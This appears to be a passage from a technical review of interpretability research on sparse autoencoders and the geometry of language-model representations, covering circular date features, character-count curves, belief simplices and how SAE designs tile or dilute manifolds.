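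The same argument works for any number of evenly spaced words if their co-occurrence depends only on the distance between them. Its predictions closely match the arrangement of months in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a large language model. The pattern also remained when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the time of year, which let the model recover the order of the months from the words that appear near each one.

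Other shapes may have a similar origin. Karkada and colleagues cite work by Korchinski and colleagues that derives the parallelogram of "king" and "queen" from co-occurrence. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument from circles to arrangements with other symmetries, including a spherical arrangement of objects in the night sky.

### Whether the model uses the arrangement

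Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder only to reconstruct which words were present, but it still arranged the months in a circle. A circle of months in a language model is therefore not evidence that the model uses the circle to calculate with dates.

A model can also develop an ordered arrangement because its task requires one, even when the data contain no correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the direction from one US city to another, such as north-west. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no pair was more frequent than another. The network still learned a map of the cities, from which a linear probe trained on some cities recovered the coordinates of others almost perfectly (R² = 0.98).

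They then tested whether the network used the map. Keeping only the directions that encode coordinates lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing them lowered it to 22.4%, about the same as guessing among four options. Prieto and colleagues suggest comparing an arrangement with co-activation to tell the two origins apart. That works in their small systems, but a language model might first acquire a circle from correlations and then use it for calculation, and only an intervention would reveal that use.

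The effects of single features are also hard to predict from their directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for every possible next token changed. Removing a feature always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder direction at that layer, but later layers can make the resulting change in the output differ between contexts. The changes may all point the same way, which means the feature has one consistent effect, or they may vary along a few dimensions or scatter widely.

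One study compared features for facts, such as the country a city is in, with features for operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, using ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 10,632 fact features with enough data, only 25 had a single consistent effect. The share whose effects had some low-dimensional structure was 14% for the ReLU SAE, 36% for TopK and 30% for Matryoshka.

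Of the 239 operation features, three had a single consistent effect and three had effects in a few dimensions. The rest had scattered effects or fitted none of the categories. Scattered effects make sense for copying, because a feature that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another must raise different tokens each time. Even so, removing nine of these features together from the TopK SAE lowered accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing random sets of similarly active features lowered it to 93.6% on average.

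The shares depend on the category cut-offs, and more than half of the fact features with enough data fit no category. Hoang and colleagues chose the fact features by intervention and the operation features by how regularly they fired, which could explain part of the difference between the groups. They compared types of feature and did not sort the dictionary by effect, so it remains open whether features with similar meanings or nearby directions also have similar effects.

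### Angles that come from the SAE

Changing the SAE can change the angles between its features, even if the activations and the text stay the same. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives limits on these angles from the L1 loss alone, without assuming anything about how the model represents concepts. For two features, the limit uses the second feature's value minus its average, divided by that average. If the second feature is sometimes off, this quantity is −1 on those inputs. At the best solution, the negative cosine of the angle between the two feature directions must lie within the range of this quantity on inputs where the first feature is off.

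Suppose the second feature has an average value of 0.5 but never falls below 0.3 when the first is off. The lowest possible result is then (0.3 − 0.5)/0.5 = −0.4, so the cosine can't exceed 0.4 and the directions must be at least 66 degrees apart. If they were closer, the SAE could lower its loss by partly merging them. Because the loss forces this separation, it is not evidence that the model itself keeps the two concepts well apart.

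Dorrell uses similar conditions to explain feature splitting, feature absorption and pairs of frequently active features that point in opposite directions. The theory describes an ideal dictionary and ignores the limits of a real encoder. SAEs met the conditions on their training data, but met them less and less as the data became less like it. Training may also end before the directions have moved far. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a JumpReLU SAE whose decoder directions stayed close to their random starting points. Separate training runs can also produce different dictionaries from the same activations.

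An angle also matters only if both features are active. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore define the effective interference between two features as

I = ρπM

where ρ is the cosine between their decoder directions, π is the share of inputs on which both fire, and M is the average product of their values on those inputs. Two features with a cosine of 0.9 don't interfere at all if they never fire together. With a cosine of 0.2, features that coincide on 10% of inputs with M = 1 have the same effective interference, 0.02, as features that coincide on 0.1% with M = 100.

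Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs of four designs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. During training, overlap between directions increased overall, while effective interference fell from an early peak. This happened because training mainly separated directions that were often active together. A map of all the angles would have shown the growing overlap but not the fall in interference.

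They also varied how freely the encoder could differ from the decoder. In the most restricted version, the encoder used the same directions as the decoder, with length one and no offset. Features that often fired together then had directions at close to right angles, or somewhat more than 90 degrees apart. When they allowed an offset, a different length or separate encoder directions, more of these pairs were less than 90 degrees apart. All versions learned from the same activations, so this difference comes from the SAE.

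This matters for the lobes in Gemma because the SAEs that Li and colleagues studied have separate encoder directions. A more restricted SAE might show a weaker link between features firing together and having similar directions, although Costa and Tolooshams measured co-activation on single inputs, not over blocks of 256 tokens. Repeating the lobe test with both kinds of SAE on the same activations would show how much the link depends on the encoder.

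## Circles, curves and simplices found in real models

Measurements over a whole dictionary mix the effects of the language model with those of the SAE's training. A narrower approach starts from a few related features. If these suggest that the activations for a concept form a particular shape, researchers can look for that shape in the activations themselves and test whether the model uses it. Researchers have found shapes this way for dates, for position in a line of text and, much less certainly, for a model's uncertainty about the text it is reading.

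### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, questioned the idea that a model represents every concept along a single direction. They first had to say when a representation in two dimensions is one thing and not two simpler things side by side. They call a representation reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

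1. The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of places are their example.
2. The representation is a mixture of separate cases, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. If each breed of dog had its own direction, a text about a poodle would use only the poodle direction.

A two-dimensional representation is irreducible if its points don't gather on a line and no rotation and shift makes its two coordinates independent. A circle of radius 1 centered at the origin is irreducible because its points spread all the way around and its coordinates depend on each other. For example, if a point's horizontal coordinate is 0.6, its vertical coordinate must be 0.8 or −0.8. Turning the axes doesn't remove this dependence.

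Real activations rarely fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The first is the mutual information between the coordinates, or how much knowing one helps predict the other, measured at the rotation that makes it smallest. The second is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a straight line. An irreducible representation scores high on the first and low on the second.

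### From clusters of features to circles

No single SAE feature can represent a circle, because each has one straight direction. Two directions could span the circle's plane, but both would then have to be active on most points. Engels and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty discourages this, so a large SAE will learn many directions spread around the circle, with only some active at a time. Neighbouring directions have similar angles, which gives a way to search for them:

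1. Group the decoder directions by the cosine between them.
2. Take one group, run a large sample of activations through the SAE, and rebuild each activation from that group's features alone. Skip activations on which none of them fire.
3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt activations and look for a shape, either by eye or with the two scores.

In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the researchers sorted about 25,000 features into 1,000 groups and looked at about half of the groups. Three groups showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first mostly reflected how strongly the features were active. When the researchers ranked all 1,000 groups by the two scores combined, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th.

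In Mistral 7B, however, the researchers inspected about 2,000 groups and found the days and months again, but nothing else clearly irreducible. They don't know whether such shapes are rare, have more than two dimensions, or went undetected because the clustering can miss features that belong to the same curve.

### Calendar arithmetic

Correlations between words are enough to produce a circle of months, and GPT-2 has such circles but cannot calculate with them. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", it gave the right day in 8 of 49 cases, about the same as guessing. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. On the equivalent task with months, Mistral got 125 of 144 right and Llama got 143.

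Engels and colleagues tested whether these two models use the circle. They took the activations on the word for the starting day, projected them onto their top five principal components, and fitted a plane in which day k lies at (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). They then moved the point for one day to the position of another, for example from Monday to Friday. If the model uses this plane to identify the day, its answer to "two days from Monday" should change from Wednesday to Sunday.

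In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt with the other day. The researchers also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle, and found that Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. They always set the rest of the activation to its average over the prompts, because other copies of the day might have interfered. The result shows that the plane is enough to specify the day, but not that the model normally relies on it alone.

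Mistral's activations for phrases like "very early on Monday" suggest that the space between days of the week has meaning, and that the days are not just seven separate corners. The early version of a day lies closer to the day before, and the late version lies closer to the day after. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* finds that gradually moving an activation in Llama 3.1 8B from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changes the output probabilities smoothly. In the same model, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits one curve to the activations for weekdays or months and another to the output probabilities, and finds that distances along the two curves roughly agree.

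None of these later tests needed an SAE. Once someone has chosen prompts about weekdays, PCA on the activations shows the circle directly, and in many layers it is the largest pattern there. In 2024, the SAE led researchers to the circles using general text, without a list of concepts to check, though a researcher might well have guessed that weekdays and months would form circles.

The SAE may also have located the plane more reliably. Engels and colleagues fitted the circle in layer 8 of Mistral twice, once using PCA on the prompts and once in the plane from the SAE group. They measured success by the model's score for the old answer minus its score for the new one, so lower is better. In layer 8 the PCA version did slightly better, at −2.58 against −2.01. When they used the same planes two layers earlier without refitting, the PCA version had almost no effect (0.03), while the SAE version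 still reached −2.32. This may be because the PCA plane fitted peculiarities of 49 similar prompts. This direct comparison covers only one task in one model.

### Distance along a curve

A circle of days puts Monday next to Tuesday, but it isn't obvious that distances in activation space should mean anything. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give conditions under which they do. They treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as years separated by a number of years, and assume that each value has its own unit vector, which changes continuously with the value. They also assume that, for nearby values, the cosine c between two vectors depends only on the distance d between the values:

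c = g(d²)

where g(0) = 1 and g falls as d grows from zero. The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2c. For small d, c is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the distance between the vectors is about

d√(−2g′(0))

Every short step along the curve is therefore proportional to the step in the concept, with the same constant throughout. Adding up the steps shows that length along the curve equals distance in the concept times that constant, as Modell and colleagues prove.

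If each year is represented by a unit vector and the cosine between neighbouring years is 0.98, each step has a length of about 0.2, and twenty years measure about 4 along the curve. Two unit vectors can be at most 2 apart in a straight line, so the curve has to bend, and over long stretches you can no longer work out how many years separate two points from their cosine.

Modell and colleagues ran their test on the years that Engels and colleagues had isolated in GPT-2 with an SAE. The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but their distances did not match the calendar because recent years were further apart. The distances matched much better, with a correlation of 0.99, on the scale log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the step from 1990 to 1999 is almost five times as long as the one from 1900 to 1909.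 This is plausible for a model trained on more text about recent events, but the researchers introduced the scale after the ordinary one had failed, so it needs to be tested on another model.

Modell and colleagues also studied dates and colours in an OpenAI text embedding model, using chosen prompts and PCA instead of an SAE. The lengths fitted a yearly cycle well (0.97) but a colour wheel only weakly. The match depended on keeping just a few principal components, although the discarded ones often had clear structure too. They also replotted the days and months from Mistral in three dimensions and found that the apparent circles weave up and down through the third dimension, which a two-dimensional plot can hide.

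### Counting characters in a line

In one case, researchers have worked out what such bends are useful for. Old emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width. To predict where a line breaks, a model must determine whether the next word fits, although it receives tokens rather than an image of the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. After a space, "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters and fit, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should break the line.

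An attribution graph for the aluminum prompt contained two features that seemed to track position in a line, one firing at about 35 to 55 characters and the other at about 45 to 65. Both came from a crosscoder with 10 million features. The researchers then rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged every feature's value at each character count. Ten features rose and fell smoothly over overlapping ranges, which grew wider further along the line.

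The overlap suggested a curve, because the reconstruction moves gradually from one decoder direction to the next as one feature fades and the next grows. On two perpendicular directions, for example, the values (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) trace a quarter of a circle. To check this without using the features, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each of the 150 counts and applied PCA. The first six principal components captured 95% of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve in that six-dimensional space. A reconstruction from the ten features followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the feature directions.

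The curvature improves resolution. On a straight line with equal spacing, the vector for 150 characters would have to be 150 times as long as the vector for one, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. A curve in six dimensions keeps the vectors at similar lengths and still separates neighbouring counts reasonably well, but some distant counts end up with related vectors, a form of interference.

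Curvature also makes it possible to compare the count with the line width. Attention scores are dot products, so if the count i and the width k were single numbers, the score would simply grow with both and wouldn't signal the end of the line. Suppose instead that they lie on a circle at the angles iα and kα. Their dot product is cos((k − i)α), which is largest when the line is full. Rotating the counts by 5α first changes it to

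cos((k − i − 5)α)

which is largest when five characters remain. The real curve is more complicated, but Gurnee and colleagues found an attention head whose weights shift the curve for counts along the curve for widths in this way. Other heads use different offsets, and together they give a finer estimate of the space left.

To test causation, the researchers removed the curve's dimensions from an early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. In the aluminum prompt, they also subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count. Doing this in only the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. The tests confirm that the model gets the count from positions in this space. The claim that it also uses the curvature is an inference from the attention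 heads' weights.

Another experiment supports the role of attention in predicting line breaks. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" in the aluminum prompt shifted these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of 180 other two-character insertions had only a moderate effect, and the few that were as disruptive mostly looked like code.

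The dictionary mattered more here than with the calendar. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the behaviour using only probes and interventions, and made little progress. They hadn't separated the current character count from the line width, and they didn't expect the model to represent the width only at line breaks. A linear probe would not have revealed the curve either, because it fits a straight line and still predicts the character count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985). Averaging and PCA work well once the researcher knows which quantity to vary, and Gurnee and colleagues learned that from the features.

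The features were hard to interpret, though. Dozens seemed to be vaguely about line breaks, and their differences became clear only on the rewrapped texts. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports similar hill-shaped features in open models and finds that automated descriptions often leave out their role in counting. Someone searching a dictionary by its descriptions could easily miss such a family of features.

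### Triangles for uncertain beliefs

Dates and character counts have known values, so researchers can check a shape against them. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Matthew Levinson, looks for shapes where nobody has such values. Suppose a model has to work out which of three hidden states produced a text, such as three styles of writing. Its belief is three probabilities that add up to 1. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the vectors for complete certainty about each state, a natural way to represent the belief is

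b = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃

If an activation represents the probabilities of three possible states, it lies in a triangle. It is at a corner when one state is certain and in the centre when all three are equally likely. Four states give a tetrahedron, and the general term for these shapes is "simplex". Earlier work had found simplices in small transformers trained on artificial sequences with known hidden states. In a test of that kind, Levinson's method partially recovered all five hidden processes, with an average R² of 0.61.

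He then applied it to Gemma-2-9B, using an SAE with 16,384 features:

1. Group decoder directions that lie close to a shared low-dimensional subspace, once into 512 groups and once into 768.
2. For each candidate group, add up the contributions of its features on a large sample of text.
3. Fit simplices with two to seven corners to the result, and choose the number of corners after which the fit stops improving much.
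4. Keep the groups that best fit a simplex with at least three corners.

Thirteen groups remained, eleven of them triangles and two tetrahedra. As a control, Levinson divided the features into random groups of the same sizes and applied the same selection, and three of these groups passed.

A group can look like a triangle merely because each of its features covers a different part of some other shape, which is called tiling. A group therefore passes the main test only if a text's position in the simplex predicts the model's next-token probabilities better than the group's best single feature does. The test uses the 50 tokens whose probabilities vary most, and treats texts near the corners and texts in the interior separately. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one version of the test.

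| Apparent subject of the group | Features | Tokens predicted better, near corners | Tokens predicted better, interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words, function words, special vocabulary | 26 | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Complexity of sentences | 22 | 100% | 58% | not tested |
| Function words, nouns, predicates | 22 | 0% | 100% | not tested |
| Grammatical person and complexity | 10 | 0% | 84% | not tested |
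| Third, first and second person | 6 | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |

No random group passed, although a caption in the paper says that one did, contradicting the numbers printed with it. Levinson treats the difference between five real groups passing and no random ones as his central result, but three random groups are very few for a comparison. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, all five passes among the 16 groups would be real groups 29% of the time. Two of the random groups also had about 50 features, so their simplex had to beat the best of many more competitors.

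Passing this test also does not show that the model represents probabilities. A position in a triangle consists of two independent numbers, which can easily predict more than a single feature can. A position on a curve tiled by features would also predict more than any one of them, since each feature covers only part of the curve. A stricter test would compare the simplex with a few features together. Levinson suggests that the 26 features in the group with the best predictions may combine several overlapping distinctions.

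The steering test required recognizable descriptions of at least two corners, and four of the five groups that passed the prediction test did not have them. The fifth group, for grammatical person, had the highest steering score of all. The score is how often a language model judged that the steered text matched the intended corner. But most of the real groups scored in the same range as the random groups, which was 0.150 to 0.358.

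In the group for grammatical person, steering worked mainly between the third-person and first-person corners. The judge hardly ever recognized the second-person corner, even in unsteered text. Levinson excluded two-cornered shapes from his search because they are no different from an ordinary linear feature, so an effect between only two corners is weak evidence for a triangle. The group also did badly in the interior, where a mixture of beliefs should matter most.

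PCA on chosen prompts could not have replaced the SAE in this search, because nobody knew which prompts to choose. The candidates are also hard to confirm, because the position each text should have in the simplex is unknown. Levinson proposes building sets of texts whose positions are known in advance, to check whether the model's activations follow them.

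## What a sparse autoencoder does to a curved representation

Several of the shapes described so far came to light through groups of features that each covered only part of a curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* examines why SAEs divide curves in this way and whether they could do otherwise. It treats an activation as a sum of points on a few manifolds:

x = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₛ

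For "a cold Monday", m₁ might be a point on a circle of days and m₂ a point on a line of temperatures. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. The researchers use the formula as a working model and don't claim that language models follow it exactly.

An SAE with low reconstruction error must preserve these shapes in its feature values, but they can be hard to find because the values that trace out one manifold may belong to dozens of features scattered through the dictionary.

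### Seven days on a circle

Suppose the days of the week lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees, and that phrases like "late on Monday" fall between them. Four features can reconstruct the whole circle if they point along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A point at 30 degrees is (0.87, 0.5), so it activates the feature pointing right at 0.87 and the one pointing up at 0.5. No point activates more than two features. But none of the four stands for a single day. For example, Sunday, Monday and Tuesday all activate the one pointing right.

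An SAE could instead learn seven features, each pointing at one day. If only one feature may be active, the smallest error for a point φ degrees from the nearest day comes from projecting the point onto that day's direction, which leaves an error of sin²φ. The error is zero on the day itself and rises to about 19% of the point's squared length midway between two days, where φ is 25.7 degrees. Averaged around the circle, it is about 6%. Allowing two neighbouring day features to be active removes the error. For example, the midpoint between Monday and Tuesday is 0.555 times the Monday direction plus 0.555 times the Tuesday direction.

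Both dictionaries can therefore reconstruct the circle exactly with two active features, but the L1 penalty is lower for the one with seven features. The total activation averages 1.27 around the circle with four features and 1.07 with seven, and it approaches 1 as the number of features grows. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, saw the same tendency when they trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle, with the loss falling slightly as they added features, up to several dozen.

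The day features are also easier to describe. But nothing in the Monday feature shows that Sunday comes before it.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, an SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of features S can rebuild every point x on it:

‖x − Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summing over the features i in S

Here ε is the allowed error. The group must not have more features than the flat space containing the manifold has dimensions. A position on a circle can be specified with one number, but the circle lies in a plane, so its limit is two. The four features above exceed this limit only because SAE features can't take negative values. They are otherwise the kind of group the definition is meant to capture.

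The paper proves that capture follows from three conditions, where k is the number of dimensions of the flat space:

1. The dictionary contains k directions that span exactly this space.
2. No two directions in the dictionary are too nearly parallel. The largest cosine between them, ignoring its sign, must be below 1/(2k − 1).
3. The reconstruction error on the manifold is small.

For a circle, the second condition requires every pair of directions to be at least 70.5 degrees apart. For the six-dimensional curve on which Claude 3.5 Haiku represents its position in a line of text, the minimum is about 85 degrees. Features for neighbouring days of the week are 51 degrees apart, so they fail the condition. Any dictionary in which broad features have split into similar narrow ones will contain pairs that are much closer still.

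The theorem also assumes that the dictionary already contains the right directions, which training would have to find. The proof replaces the SAE's encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a procedure that picks directions one at a time and recalculates all their values after each choice. Those values can be negative, so two perpendicular directions are enough to capture a circle. The theorem shows that a good dictionary makes capture possible, but not that a trained SAE will achieve it.

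A dictionary with more features than it needs can represent the manifold in other ways. In tiling, each region of the manifold has its own feature, and moving along the manifold switches one feature off and the next on. (The paper calls this "shattering" and uses "tiling" more broadly.) Dilution spreads the manifold across many overlapping features. Several fire at every point, the active set changes gradually along the manifold, and no small group represents the whole manifold. For the days, this might mean twenty features pointing in different directions around the circle, with five or six active at a time.

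### Known shapes and real concepts

To see which of these happens in training, the researchers built data from 48 known manifolds, six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, disks and line segments. They placed each manifold at random in a 128-dimensional space and made every data point the sum of points from four of them. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 features, with K between 3 and 25, and tested how well a few features could rebuild each manifold's known contribution with all other features set to zero.

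The SAEs used the same features for unrelated manifolds when very few features were active, and spread each manifold over redundant features when many were. They captured the manifolds best in between, near four active features (K = 4). This is lower than expected, because the eight types of manifold occupy 2.6 dimensions on average, so fully rebuilding four of them takes about ten active features. Even the best SAE in this test must therefore have left out part of most data points.

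The researchers next trained SAEs of five types (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19, using 500 million tokens and 32,768 or 65,536 features. For nine concepts, including colours, ages, temperatures, years and the formality of a sentence, they collected activations from texts in which the concept varied, such as "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside". They then added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most of what was left.

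The explained variance kept rising as features were added well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold occupies, which suggests dilution. The published curve is an average over concepts and SAE types, so there could be a simple concept that some SAE does capture but that isn't visible in the average. The results are also harder to interpret than those of the synthetic test, because nobody knows a manifold's exact contribution to a real activation. For example, sentences that differ in formality also differ in many other ways, and some of the extra features may encode those differences.

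The behaviour of individual features supports the same conclusion. For the years, most of the SAEs learned features for the last digit, which fire on every tenth year, along with features for the decade. For the days of the week, different features were strongest in different parts of the space, much as in the seven-feature example.

According to the paper, this could explain some earlier disappointments with SAEs, including poor steering and features that change between training runs. Steering could go wrong on the circle, for example, because Wednesday lies 103 degrees from Monday. Adding Wednesday's direction at full strength to the point for Monday gives a point in the direction of Tuesday, about 25% too far from the centre. The explanation is plausible for ordered concepts, but the researchers didn't test it on the earlier steering experiments, and many of the concepts in those experiments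 have no obvious curve.

### Grouping features by when they fire

If a manifold is spread over many features, the angles between their decoder directions are an unreliable guide to which features belong together. The four features that capture a circle are at 90 or 180 degrees to one another, so a search for similar directions would group none of them. Angles work better for a tiled circle, where each feature lies close to its neighbours. Engels and colleagues used angles to find the days of the week in GPT-2.

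Counting how often features fire together has its own problems. Even after a correction for how common each feature is, two features may coincide only because a third one, or a shared topic, tends to bring both along. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* deals with this by borrowing the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of active features a probability proportional to

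exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over all pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two features when the state of all the others is fixed, and it is zero if they are then independent. With a coupling of 0.5, switching on feature j multiplies the odds that feature i is active by e², or about 7.4. With −0.5, it divides them by the same amount.

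The method then works roughly as follows:

1. Record which features are active on each input, ignoring how strongly.
2. Fit the couplings to these records.
3. Sort the features into groups with strong couplings, whether positive or negative.
4. Apply PCA to each group's feature values, and keep the groups in which a few dimensions dominate.

Negative couplings matter because the features that tile a manifold exclude one another. In the paper's scheme, capture gives mostly positive couplings, tiling gives negative ones, and dilution gives a mixture. Real cases won't always match these patterns. In the four-feature circle, the features pointing left and right never fire together, and neither do those pointing up and down, so two of the six pairs have negative couplings even though nothing is diluted.

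On the synthetic data, the couplings formed blocks that matched the true manifolds, most clearly with about 8 to 16 active features. For Llama, the researchers compared five similarity measures on three manifolds (colours, days and temperature), with only three features for each. Ising couplings and a much simpler measure, the probability that one feature fires given that another does, separated the three groups most clearly. Ordinary correlations and the angles between decoder directions failed to separate them. Nine features are too few to rank the methods, and the comparison gives no reason to prefer the Ising model to the simple probability.

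The Ising method, applied to a whole BatchTopK dictionary, found groups for temperature, colour and political bias without those concepts being specified in advance. It also found a manifold that nobody had described before, which appears to track how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. The method is useful for finding scales like this one, which researchers would be unlikely to think of writing prompts for. The paper offers this interpretation as a hypothesis and reports no test of whether Llama uses the scale or whether positions along it match people's judgments of uncertainty.

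Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), however, report little success recovering manifolds from their own SAEs on vision models in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, using methods that included Ising-style couplings. They also measured grouping on synthetic data with 128 known concepts, half of them curved. On average, the single best SAE feature for a concept recovered 36% of the variance in that concept's contribution. Grouping the features by partial correlation, another measure of direct links, raised this to 65%. When concepts tended to occur together, grouping by partial correlation recovered only 59%, and a different grouping method fell from 60% to 41%. Concepts in real text are correlated too, so groups found this way may mix features from separate manifolds.

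### The shape each design expects

Some of the trouble comes from the encoder. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out which inputs can activate a feature in each type of SAE. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a feature fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can single out a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all others. Suppose three concepts lie in the same direction at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. Any feature that fires on the middle one also fires on at least one of its neighbours.

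A TopK SAE keeps only the K largest feature activations for each input, so whether a feature fires depends on how strongly the others activate. The regions where features fire differ mainly by angle, and the fixed K suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested both limits on clusters of synthetic points. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU features identified a cluster perfectly when a straight line could separate it from the rest, but their F1 score never exceeded 0.5 for a cluster that lay among others. A second test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of the variance in a cluster only if K was larger than its number of dimensions, while the other designs used more features for clusters with more dimensions. On Llama's representations of the days of the week, the regions that features covered also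 differed between SAE types as this analysis predicts, with angular regions for TopK and flat boundaries for L1.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed SpaDE, an SAE without these two limits. Each of its features has a location in activation space, and the features nearest to an activation become active, with values that add up to 1. SpaDE identified both kinds of cluster perfectly in the two-dimensional test, and it had the most specific features on a vision model and on a small language model trained on an artificial grammar.

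These experiments mostly used mutually exclusive concepts, such as the classes of photographs. SpaDE has more difficulty when an activation is a sum of several concepts. If an activation combines one of seven days with one of seven colours, an ordinary SAE can represent every combination with 14 features, one for each day and each colour. SpaDE needs 49 locations, one for each combination, because each location must represent a whole activation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* proves more generally that such locations tile the combined shape and don't lie near the separate manifolds that make it up. On Llama, SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance, compared with at least 84% for the five standard SAE types.

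### Curves that use up the dictionary

Tiling reduces readability, and tiling a common manifold may also take up features that could have represented rarer concepts. Michaud and colleagues treat training as dividing N features among the concepts in the data. They assume that the ith most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that giving a concept n features reduces the loss on it to n^−β. When β is small, the loss falls slowly, and a few more features always reduce it further.

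If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as large finds 5.4 times as many concepts. A single manifold can take up most of the dictionary. In one simulation, the most common concept was a manifold with a small β, and every other concept needed just one feature. Out of 100 million features, only about 3 million went to different concepts, and the rest went to the manifold.

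Whether this happens in practice depends on two unknown numbers, α and β. For points on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, low enough to cause problems. They estimated α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often the features of Gemma Scope SAEs fire. But in their formula the slope equals −(1 + α), so the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, would make α negative. They present the estimate as speculative.

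Their most reassuring result came from letting the points vary in length as well as direction, as real activations do. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs then stopped benefiting from extra features after about two per dimension, one for each sign. For a circle, that gives the four features in the first example. A likely reason is that a flat boundary can't isolate a fixed range of angles when lengths vary. A day feature with a threshold of 0.9 fires within 26 degrees of its direction if the point has length 1, but within 63 degrees if it has length 2, so it also fires for the neighbouring days.

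By the same reasoning, the result may not hold for TopK SAEs, whose features do separate inputs by angle. Michaud and colleagues didn't include them in this experiment. They also looked for crowding in real dictionaries, where features that tile a manifold very finely should point in almost the same direction. In some Gemma Scope SAEs, between 10 and 100 features had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97, and in the one they examined closely, those neighbours never fired. An SAE for an image model had many more near-duplicates, though these may have been plain copies. The evidence so far suggests that language model SAEs use more features on a manifold than they need, but not that manifolds take up most of the dictionary.

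### Why some layers are harder to reconstruct

A larger dictionary usually reconstructs activations better, by an amount that depends on the layer. For a given number of active features, the error falls roughly as n^−α, where n is the dictionary size. (This α is unrelated to the previous one.) An earlier study of one layer of GPT-4 found an α of 0.181, so doubling the dictionary there lowers the error by about 12%. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) estimated α separately for each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope. They also measured how many dimensions each layer's activations locally occupy and how strongly the activations curve away from a flat surface.

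In the 9B model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in α between layers, and larger dictionaries helped less where curvature was high. Curvature and α both change gradually through the network, so they might seem related even if they are not. Zaher and colleagues therefore held out whole blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their α. Curvature and dimension together explained 83% of the variation in one model and 96% in the other, more than any formula based only on a layer's depth.

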